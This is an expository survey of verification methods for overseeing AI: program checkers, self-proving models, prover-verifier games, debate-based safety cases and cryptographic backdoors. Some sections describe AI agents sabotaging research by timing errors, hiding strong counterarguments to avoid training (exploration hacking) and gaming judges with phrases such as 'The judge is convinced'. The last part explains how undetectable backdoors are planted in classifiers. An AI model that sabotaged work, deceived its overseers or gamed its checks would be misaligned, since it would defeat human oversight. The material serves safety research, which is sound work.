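Questions such as whether most of a million summaries are fair are at the other extreme. If the true share is well above half, the answer is robust, but the verifier can estimate that share from a small sample without a prover. Single-prover proofs are useful for tasks between these extremes, where the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but still tolerates some errors. Such tasks may be uncommon, because an early answer that decides the direction of an inquiry can change everything after it. Chen and colleagues list finding realistic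 examples as future work.

Even for a robust task, a single-prover proof, like a debate, passes on any bias that people share. The single-prover protocols also require someone to write out the whole computation beforehand as a circuit, including how each question depends on earlier answers. In Li and colleagues' debates, Alice can instead break up the problem as she goes. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to specify as a circuit.

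## Program checking, self-correction and models that prove their answers

Many computations are exactly defined, unlike human judgement. For some of them, a user can check an answer with little computation and without knowing how the program reached it.

### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined program checkers in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A checker for a program P that is supposed to compute a function f is a randomised algorithm that receives an input x and may run P on x and on other inputs. With high probability, the checker must accept P(x) if P is correct on every input and reject it if P(x) is wrong. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, either verdict is allowed. The checker's own work must take less time than computing f, so it can't just recompute the answer.

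Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found a test of this kind for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose a program instead returns a matrix C with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). The checker picks a random vector of 0s and 1s, say (1, 1). Multiplying B by this vector gives (2, 3), and multiplying A by the result gives (8, 18). Multiplying C by the same vector gives (8, 19), so C is wrong.

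The vector (0, 1) also exposes the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it, so one test catches it half the time. The chance is at least a half for any wrong product. If C has an error in some column, flipping the vector's entry for that column changes the discrepancy, so at most one of the two vectors can miss the error. Twenty tests therefore miss an error less than once in a million. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, each test takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

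Freivalds's test never runs the program again, but other checkers do. Suppose a program P is meant to decide whether two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their points, and it outputs that G and H differ. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the chosen graph's labels and runs P on the shuffled graph and G. As in the earlier proof that a number is not a square, a correct program's output agrees with the coin every time if G and H differ, but any program's output agrees with it only half the time if they are the same.

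Program checking is also a kind of interactive proof. In general, a prover may need to do more than compute the function f, but a checker queries the program only for values of f, so any correct program for f can pass.

### Self-testing and self-correction

A checker can reject a wrong answer but does not supply the right one. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that for some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to get the right answer on every input, a technique they called self-correction.

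The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Take f(x) = 7x modulo 100, and suppose the program P that computes f is wrong on five of the 100 inputs. For example, P(12) returns 85 instead of 84. To correct this, we pick a random r and compute P(12 + r) − P(r). If r is 30, this is P(42) − P(30) = 94 − 10 = 84.

The number r is equally likely to be any input, and so is 12 + r. Each of the two calls therefore has a 5 per cent chance of returning a wrong answer, and the trial is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. The majority answer from five independent trials is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. This holds for every x, including those on which P always fails.

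Self-correction relies on P being usually right, which a self-tester can check without a trusted copy of f. For linear functions, the tester picks random pairs x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that if this equation fails for a small enough fraction δ of pairs, P agrees with some linear function on all but at most 2δ of the inputs. That function could still be 8x instead of 7x, so the tester also computes a corrected value at 1 and compares it with 7.

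### Random self-reducibility

Self-correction works here because linear functions are random self-reducible: we can compute f(x) for any x from the values of f at a few random inputs, each of which has the same distribution whatever x is. Discrete logarithms have this property too. In the earlier example, the task was to find which exponent of 3 gives 12 modulo 17. We can pick a random exponent, say 5, and multiply 12 by 3⁵, which gives 9 modulo 17. If a program finds that the exponent of 9 is 2, we subtract 5 to get the exponent of 12, which is −3, or 13 modulo 16. For a fixed prime, we can therefore use a program that finds most exponents to find all of them.

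Most tasks given to language models have no such structure. To self-correct a model's opinion of a contract, we would need to turn the contract into a random one, get the model's opinion of that, and use it to recover the answer for the original. Nobody knows an operation that does this. Rephrasing the question gives the model nearly the same input, so it may make the same mistake. Asking several times and taking the majority answer doesn't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

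Many well-defined problems probably lack the property as well. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow proved that if an NP-complete problem had a random self-reduction that chose all its queries in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Where the property holds, it has uses beyond fixing bugs, such as removing some hidden backdoors from a network.

### Self-proving models

If we can't derive a reliable answer from an unreliable model, we can train the model to prove its answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a student who gets an answer from a model that scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks. Because the score is an average, the student can learn little from it about whether this answer is correct.

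A self-proving model gives an answer and then attempts to prove to a fixed, human-written verifier that the answer is correct. Soundness holds for every input and every prover, so the verifier accepts a wrong answer from any model with at most a small probability s. Completeness holds only on average, and is measured by the model's *verifiability*, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer on an input drawn from a stated distribution. A model with verifiability β is correct on at least a fraction β − s of those inputs.

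Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. To prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the model supplies the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53. The verifier therefore never accepts a false answer, which means the soundness error is zero. For example, it rejects 51 because 51 does not divide 212. It also rejects 1, which divides both numbers, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no integer coefficients can produce 1.

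The model can be trained in two ways. In transcript learning, it learns to imitate interactions that the verifier accepted. An efficient honest prover can supply these interactions. A developer can sometimes also produce them by working backwards, for example by multiplying known primes to get a number whose factors are already known. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model learns from its own attempts that the verifier accepts. This method needs no example interactions, but the model must sometimes succeed at the start to have anything to learn from. The paper's convergence theorem covers only transcript learning and assumes concavity, which generally fails for neural networks.

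The experiment used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In the last row, the training examples also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

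Training with verifier feedback was slow, and that one run took over a month on a single graphics processor. The paper's text gives a slightly different final figure for the run, 79.3 per cent. The models trained with intermediate steps also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy the algorithm line by line.

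After plain transcript learning, the model failed to prove 39.7 per cent of its answers, but only 1.2 per cent of its answers were wrong. About 97 per cent of the answers that the verifier rejected were therefore correct. A rejection is thus only weak evidence of an error, although an accepted proof shows that the answer is correct. Computers can already find greatest common divisors almost instantly, so the experiment shows that the training works but not that it is needed for this task.

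Training models on whether a verifier accepts their output has since become common. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train large language models, as an implementation of their method. But the rewards often come from comparing answers with a known solution or from running tests on code. There is no known solution to compare with when a user asks a new question, and a wrong program can pass every test. Such training can therefore improve accuracy without giving the guarantee that a sound verifier would.

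### Verifying a trained model

A customer who pays for a trained model may want to check the model as a whole. The customer can easily use a sample of labelled examples to estimate that the model errs, say, 12 per cent of the time, but it is hard to know whether another model of the same type would err only 3 per cent of the time. Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification for this problem. The party that trained the model proves that the model is close to the best in its class, and the verifier has some labelled data of its own. For some classes the verifier needs far less data than it would need to train a model, but for others it needs almost as much. The guarantee is an average over the data, so a verified model can still be wrong on any particular input. Chen and colleagues used proximity proofs for robust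 computations, and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) brings these proofs to this area.

### Training the verifier as well

All these methods need someone to design a verifier for the task. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed learning the verifier instead. In a prover-verifier game, one network sends a message supporting a claim, and a weaker network learns to decide whether the claim is true.

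In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) extend the game to several rounds and let the verifier query the prover. The verifier's loss is its worst-case error rate on true claims plus its worst-case error rate on false ones, and the prover gains when the verifier accepts. They prove that, if the problem has a valid proof system, the two networks form one exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds. An equilibrium of the 2021 game need not be a valid proof system.

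Training is unlikely to reach that equilibrium, because the theorem concerns the worst input and training minimises the average error on a sample. Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on Python programs, some of which had a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The two best protocols made the verifier around 11 per cent more accurate than one trained alone. When the researchers changed the training to stop verifiers from rejecting too often, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while accuracy under the protocols changed little on average. Part of the original gain therefore came from a poorly trained baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety and that they train a strong model to mislead a weaker one.

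In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used the 2021 prover-verifier game to make language models' solutions easier for people to follow. One prover was trained to help the verifier and another to fool it. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier more resistant to attack during training. However, a model trained to be checkable as well as correct may lose some accuracy, which researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a fixed solver to find the answer and trains a second model to write a checkable solution with the same answer.

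*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that prover-verifier games have mainly been used for training, whereas a verifier checks a self-proving model's answer each time someone uses the model. A learned verifier could also check answers during use, but its soundness would be weaker. In the basic setting of *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), the verifier has a small error rate only on reasoning drawn from the same distribution as its training examples. Training a prover to fool the verifier would reward reasoning from outside that distribution.

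Language models without special training can contradict themselves when they check answers. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a counting problem whose correct answer is 48. A model marked the answer 54 as incorrect, then endorsed it in its written feedback.

### Which outputs have cheap checkers

Formal mathematics is the clearest case. In the proof language Lean, a small program checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. Dafny checks that a program meets a formal specification, using annotations that a model can write. DRAT is a format for proofs that a Boolean formula, such as a 3SAT instance, has no satisfying assignment.

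These proofs can be very long, and interactive protocols may help. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) shows how to certify one kind of unsatisfiability proof by questioning separate provers, and includes a proof-of-concept implementation. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, a tool that searches a system's possible states for violations of its specification.

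Language models can already produce many such proofs, but not reliably. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as provers on 100 cases, including the graph problem above. GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62, including 16 of the 24 that used Lean, Dafny or DRAT. This pass rate applies only to these 100 cases, because Shu and colleagues kept cases that Sol could solve when shown the reference solution and that at least one weaker model failed. In one set of 40 multi-round cases, 7 of Sol's 16 failures involved mishandling the protocol or its tools.

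All of these checkers compare an output with a specification, which can be wrong. If we require only that a sorting program's output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. We also have to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Sorting is simple enough to specify correctly, but few people could write a complete specification of a web browser. Likewise, Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

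For ordinary code, developers therefore rely mostly on tests, which are easy to run but cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Developers may still be able to prove a narrow property formally, such as that a program never writes outside a certain folder. But nobody has a specification that a program could use to check whether a summary is fair or a plan is safe. Chen and colleagues see the same problem with classical interactive proofs, which assume a mathematically defined computation, so Chen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle.

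## What is lost when oversight is modelled as a prover and a verifier

The theorems about debate concern ideal players and a judge whose answers are right by definition, but a developer needs to know whether a particular system will do serious harm. UK AISI's debate sketch outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and sets out what is needed to get from the theorems to that conclusion.

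In the sketch, a company uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for research on AI. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. The argument for safety has four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its strategy.
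2. At any such equilibrium, only a small fraction of answers are wrong.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a limit ε, because the company keeps training the agent on new debates.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to a disaster.

The theorems support the second claim, and they help with the first by showing that good strategies exist for debaters of realistic size. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answer as having people judge every branch of the argument, but not that this answer is true, so even the second claim needs a further premise. UK AISI concludes that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

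*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that alignment safety cases mostly justify systems that developers have already built. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The third claim partly addresses this objection by extending the argument into the period when the system is in use.

### Judges who share a mistake

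Random slips by judges average out over many debates, but mistakes that most people make do not. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, proposes assuming only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, rather than assuming a perfect judge. Nobody needs to know which questions those are. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may overwrite the judge's answers to any set of questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

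The difficulty is that ε is measured against "all questions". A commenter on the post gave an example about computer programs, and the same problem arises with drug trials. Questions about one drug are far less than 1 per cent of the questions people normally answer. If ε is 1 per cent, Bob could overwrite every answer about the drug, and Alice could never win. The alternative is to measure ε against the questions that trained debaters ask the judge. This limits Bob, but it makes the assumption about people harder to defend, because the debaters may have learned to ask the kind of question that people get wrong.

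The commenter also asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to spend more time and expertise on some questions and see how the answers change. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second method finds the most caution that still leaves the system useful, which may be less than human error requires.

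A debate can also go wrong even when people judge every final question correctly. Alice might use a word such as "safe" in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not. UK AISI hopes a later protocol will combine the two.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes human error in its guarantee. Anyone who applies its method has to supply bounds, for each round, on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. These bounds have to hold however the conversation has gone so far, because the model's answers influence what the person asks next.

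### Experiments with human and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate corrects judges who start with false beliefs. The experiments covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the 507 participants began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. The share of participants who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it.

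Debate was compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, true or false, and the judge questions it. In consultancy, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. The result favours debate only modestly, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

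When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate added nothing to accuracy.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. These results matter for the safety case because UK AISI expects a model that simulates human judges to decide most debates during training.

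Increasing the number of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when the panel mixed different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time.

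Earlier experiments also gave mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to succeed. They found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

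### Steering a judge with true evidence

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or early emphasis on a chosen fact, while the facts of the story stayed the same. The researchers split the devices equally between the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

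No single device had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one of six language models. More importantly, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. The study shows that people are vulnerable to rhetoric in a debate transcript, but it does not measure how well an opponent who could respond would protect them.

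A debater can influence a judge even when the verdict is right. Suppose a bridge is unsafe and Alice has to show that it is. She can choose true evidence that also suggests the bridge's maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked about and Bob has no reason to dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives this example and analyses this freedom in doubly-efficient debate.

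In that protocol, Alice reports a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors, so she can raise every report slightly if some hidden hypothesis is true and lower every report slightly if it is false. For a procedure with the lowest sensitivity, K = 1, shifts of up to 1/2,400 (about 0.04 percentage points) hardly affect her chance of winning. The information in the transcript about the hypothesis grows with the number of rounds times the square of the shift, so shifts of this size could reveal much about whether the hypothesis is true after several million rounds.

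Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over recent rounds. With a window of 256 rounds, an Alice who shifts her reports by 1/2,400 wins at most one time in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time. Bob can catch smaller shifts with a longer window, but the judge then has more to check.

The theorem measures how much a transcript reveals about the hidden hypothesis. It does not show that a judge would notice the pattern, let alone come to believe something false. A selective one-page account of the bridge could mislead a reader, and the proposed check would not detect this if every probability were accurate.

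The same freedom exists wherever a task has many correct solutions. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a model that always writes correct code but chooses versions that are easier to attack later. One proposed remedy is to make the model choose randomly among good solutions so that it can't favour those that serve some other aim, but no method yet guarantees this.

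### What training finds

Even if honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, training may never reach that equilibrium. It may settle on strategies that only a large change could improve. UK AISI has no good evidence that this won't happen, and worries more about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might know a strong counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning of it.

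The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards. Nobody knows how to get one, but one idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, the earlier training probably did not miss a strong reply from Bob, although a Bob who is still holding back would produce the same result. UK AISI is optimistic because missed reward is easier to define than a hidden goal. But the evidence is useful only if the judge rewards the right answers, because more exploration against a bad judge finds more ways to fool it.

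Experiments show that this can happen. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges the output. When only Alice spoke, she learned tricks such as impersonation and writing "The judge is convinced". Debate reduced such behaviour. When the judge was deliberately weakened, letting Alice answer Bob's criticism brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training, about as fast as the normal judge's.

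Oversight may be less likely to succeed when the gap in skill between judge and debaters is wider. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in skill. The success rate fell in all four games as the supervised model became stronger.

### Learning what convinces the judge

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that learning, not computational hardness, should be central to scalable oversight. They doubt that any AI system will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A model's advantage over people may therefore consist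 mainly of facts and patterns it has learned.

In this model, the debaters don't know the judge's rule in advance. In each round, a Proposer answers a question and a Responder argues against the answer. Both see the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer.

Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up every day, and the Proposer can use one of two arguments. One is decisive, meaning the judge gives the right verdict whatever the Responder says. With the other, the judge follows the Responder. The Proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the argument that isn't decisive. If the Responder always agrees, the judge then approves the wrong answer every day, and the Proposer never changes it. If the Responder always contradicts the Proposer, the Proposer loses 1.5 times on average before it finds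 the right answer and the decisive argument.

A Responder that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to contradict the Proposer, because in the worst case the Proposer has the right answer and the decisive argument, and wins whatever the Responder does. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses the Responder could have avoided. A Responder trained on its actual results would probably learn to contradict even without this change, so the example is a stronger objection to the formal objective than to debate in practice.

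In the second, more troubling example, debaters can give wrong answers in half of all rounds even when both minimise avoidable losses. Debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake on the same problem. This suggests that cooperation may sometimes be better for training, but the proof assumes that both debaters want to find the right answer, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that.

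A few wrong verdicts from the judge can also cause many more mistakes by the debaters. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, its error rate can approach the rate at which those answers are corrupted. This can be impossible in learning by debate. If the debaters would make d mistakes on a problem with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause 200 mistakes, up to a constant factor.

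Lechner and colleagues write that earlier work largely ignored learning. This is a little unfair, because prover-estimator debate includes advice on how to update the players, and the first claim of the safety case is about training. But neither shows that training can find the good strategies.

### Where the errors fall

A 0.1 per cent error rate can be safe when errors fall at random but unsafe when the agent chooses when to make them. Suppose an agent takes a million actions in 500 separate runs of 2,000, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. The agent makes 1,000 errors, an average of two per run. If they fall at random, only about one run in 21,000 will contain ten or more. If the agent can choose when to err, it can sabotage 100 runs by making ten errors in each, and its error rate will still be 0.1 per cent.

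UK AISI assumes that each error does as much damage as possible, and requires that a disaster take more bad actions than the agent can commit in one run. This means errors must be limited in every run, not just on average across runs. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to continue a plan from one run to the next, though copies of the same model might still act alike without communicating.

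The company would also hold several debates about each finished paper and reject the paper if it failed any of them. If each debate independently missed a flaw one time in ten, three debates would all miss it one time in a thousand. But a flaw that exploits a bias the judges share could pass all three. Further training would not correct the flaw, because the judges would keep rewarding it.

Errors can collect in these blind spots even if the agent does not plan it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. Models that share weights or training data may also make the same mistakes, so five papers that agree may provide little more evidence than one. The paper, whose co-authors include the debate researchers Irving and Pfau, acknowledges that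 debate has no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

The third and fourth claims fail altogether if a single action could be disastrous, because retraining would come too late. UK AISI suggests that an agent could debate possible actions before taking any. It also hopes that people will make fewer errors on more serious matters, but has no evidence for this.

### Questions without an agreed answer

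The theorems also assume that each question has a right answer. When judges differ, doubly-efficient debate covers only procedures that return the right yes-or-no answer more than two thirds of the time. Suppose the procedure is to ask a random member of the public whether a hospital should give a scarce drug to the younger of two patients. If 55 per cent would say yes, the guarantee doesn't apply.

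Debate could still help settle a factual question about opinion, such as whether more than half of a certain group would say yes. But someone has to choose the group, the wording and the share that counts as enough, and people who disagree about the drug may disagree about those choices too. Bias is also harder to detect on a contested question, because there is no answer key to check the judge's decisions against. For example, Carro and colleagues cite their own earlier evidence that judges can favour whichever debater speaks second, which would show up as wrong answers on a factual question.

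UK AISI avoids the problem by limiting its research agent to conceptual and empirical questions and excluding value judgements. This limit is reasonable for a question such as how to store data efficiently, but it is harder to maintain when the company asks the agent whether a new model is safe enough to release, since the answer depends partly on how much risk people should accept.

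## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The protocols described so far check a model's answers. A supervisor might prefer to examine the model itself, before anyone relies on it, for bad behaviour that ordinary tests have not triggered. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether this can work if whoever trained the model is dishonest.

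"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can estimate the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company may have secretly trained the classifier so that a small change to any application, such as different last digits in the amount requested, gets the loan approved. The company could then sell these changes to applicants. Applications with the right change almost never occur by chance, so the bank's accuracy test will almost certainly not include one.

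### Undetectability as a game

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces the honest training algorithm, Train, and outputs a classifier and a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier puts in the opposite class.

The definition of undetectability resembles that of secrecy for encryption, with trained models in place of ciphertexts. A referee secretly runs either Train or Backdoor and gives the resulting classifier, without any key, to a tester. The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from Train and Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable. In the black-box version, the tester can only choose inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also gets the model's full description, including every weight. A tester can measure accuracy,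 so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce it.

Non-replicability, a separate property, concerns whether people who see the backdoor in use can learn to use it themselves. Suppose a clerk at the bank collects applications from before and after the company altered them. The formal definition is a game in which the clerk has the classifier and can ask for the altered version of any input. She wins if she produces two nearby inputs that the classifier puts in different classes, without reusing an altered input she received. Many classifiers have such pairs even without a backdoor, so the definition requires only that someone who has the classifier but sees no altered inputs could win almost as often as she does.

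### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that undetectable backdoors exist in three settings.

| Training method | What the tester sees | Assumption | Can onlookers copy the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | No |
| Random Fourier features | Everything | Worst-case lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Yes |
| A simple random ReLU network | Everything | The planted clique problem is hard | Yes |

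The first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Cryptographers can build them from any one-way function. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever output the company wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To distinguish the two classifiers by queries, a tester without the secret key would have to find an input on which they differ, which would mean forging a signature and breaking the signature scheme.

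The clerk's collection doesn't help her, because a good signature scheme stays secure even against someone who has seen many valid signatures. She might still find an ordinary weakness in the classifier, but she could have found it without the collection by putting her own key into a copy of the classifier and making her own examples.

This construction needs inputs longer than a signature, so an image is large enough but a short loan form may not be. Someone who reads the network's weights may recognise the signature check, but they still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

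The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who reads the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht that trains only the final layer of a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). It multiplies the inputs by these weights, adds up the results and a random offset, and outputs the cosine of 2π times the total. Adding a whole number to the total leaves the output unchanged, while adding a half-integer such as 3.5 reverses its sign.

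The company uses weights that look random but are chosen so that adding a secret vector s to the input changes each hidden unit's total by almost exactly a half-integer, which flips the sign of the unit's output. Suppose two units output 0.8 and −0.5, and the final layer gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The score is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, which means "yes". Adding s changes the outputs to −0.8 and 0.5 and the score to −0.08, which means "no". The answer may not flip if the original score is extremely close to 0, because the changes are not exact half-integers.

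Undetectability relies on the hardness of a problem called continuous learning with errors. The input is a list of random vectors, each paired with a number between 0 and 1. The task is to tell whether the numbers are random or were computed by measuring each vector along a secret direction, scaling the result, adding a little noise and keeping only the fractional part. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that an efficient algorithm for this task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A variant of their proof shows that telling the company's weights from ordinary Gaussian ones is equally hard.

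Suppose someone had a detector for the backdoor. We could take vectors of unknown origin, use them as the hidden layer's weights, train the final layer as usual and run the detector on the result. Ordinary vectors would give exactly the network that honest training produces, and patterned vectors would give exactly the backdoored one. The detector would therefore solve the hard problem by distinguishing the two kinds of vectors. This argument holds for any efficient way of training the final layer, including methods meant to make it robust.

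The secret change can be limited to about d^(1/c) of the d input values, for any constant c. If d is a million and c is 4, that is about 32 values, but the proof then relies on a lattice problem in only about 32 dimensions, which a computer can easily solve. The theorem is about what happens as inputs grow, so it does not establish whether a backdoor in a network of a given size would escape detection.

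This backdoor is easy to copy because the company adds the same s to every input. Anyone who has both the original and changed versions of one application can subtract the original from the changed version to get s. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

If the bank demanded an interactive proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the company could truthfully provide one, because it tampers only with the random numbers. The bank would also have to control the randomness, for example by supplying it. This is possible if the bank is only renting computing power, but much harder if the bank relies on the company's expertise to choose the training method.

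The third construction uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages many such units with random weights and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. In the backdoored version, the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves few of the inputs. Detecting such a direction is a form of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), and a detector for the backdoor would solve it, by the same argument as before. Sparse PCA is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to tell whether someone has added a group of fully interconnected points to a random graph. Adding a vector in the secret direction to the network's input raises the average, so this backdoor can turn "no" into "yes" but not the reverse.

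This backdoor lets the company do little that other people can't. Suppose ordinary inputs have length 1, which gives an average of about 0.40, and the variance in the secret direction is twice normal. Adding a vector of length 2 in that direction raises the average to about 1.20. But adding a vector of length 2 in any other direction at right angles to the input raises it to about 0.89. The threshold has to be near 0.40 to separate ordinary inputs, so either change would produce a "yes".

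### Certifying robustness

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers would like to train classifiers without adversarial examples, and to certify that a given classifier has none. Suppose a training algorithm always produced such robust classifiers, but someone could plant undetectable backdoors in them. Every input to a backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one. An efficient certifier that never approved a backdoored classifier would therefore reject almost all of the robust ones too.

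If the certifier can only query the classifier, the signature construction extends this argument to every training algorithm, including future ones. Searching for adversarial examples would not help, because finding one would require forging a signature. A long search that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a classifier from an untrusted source is robust.

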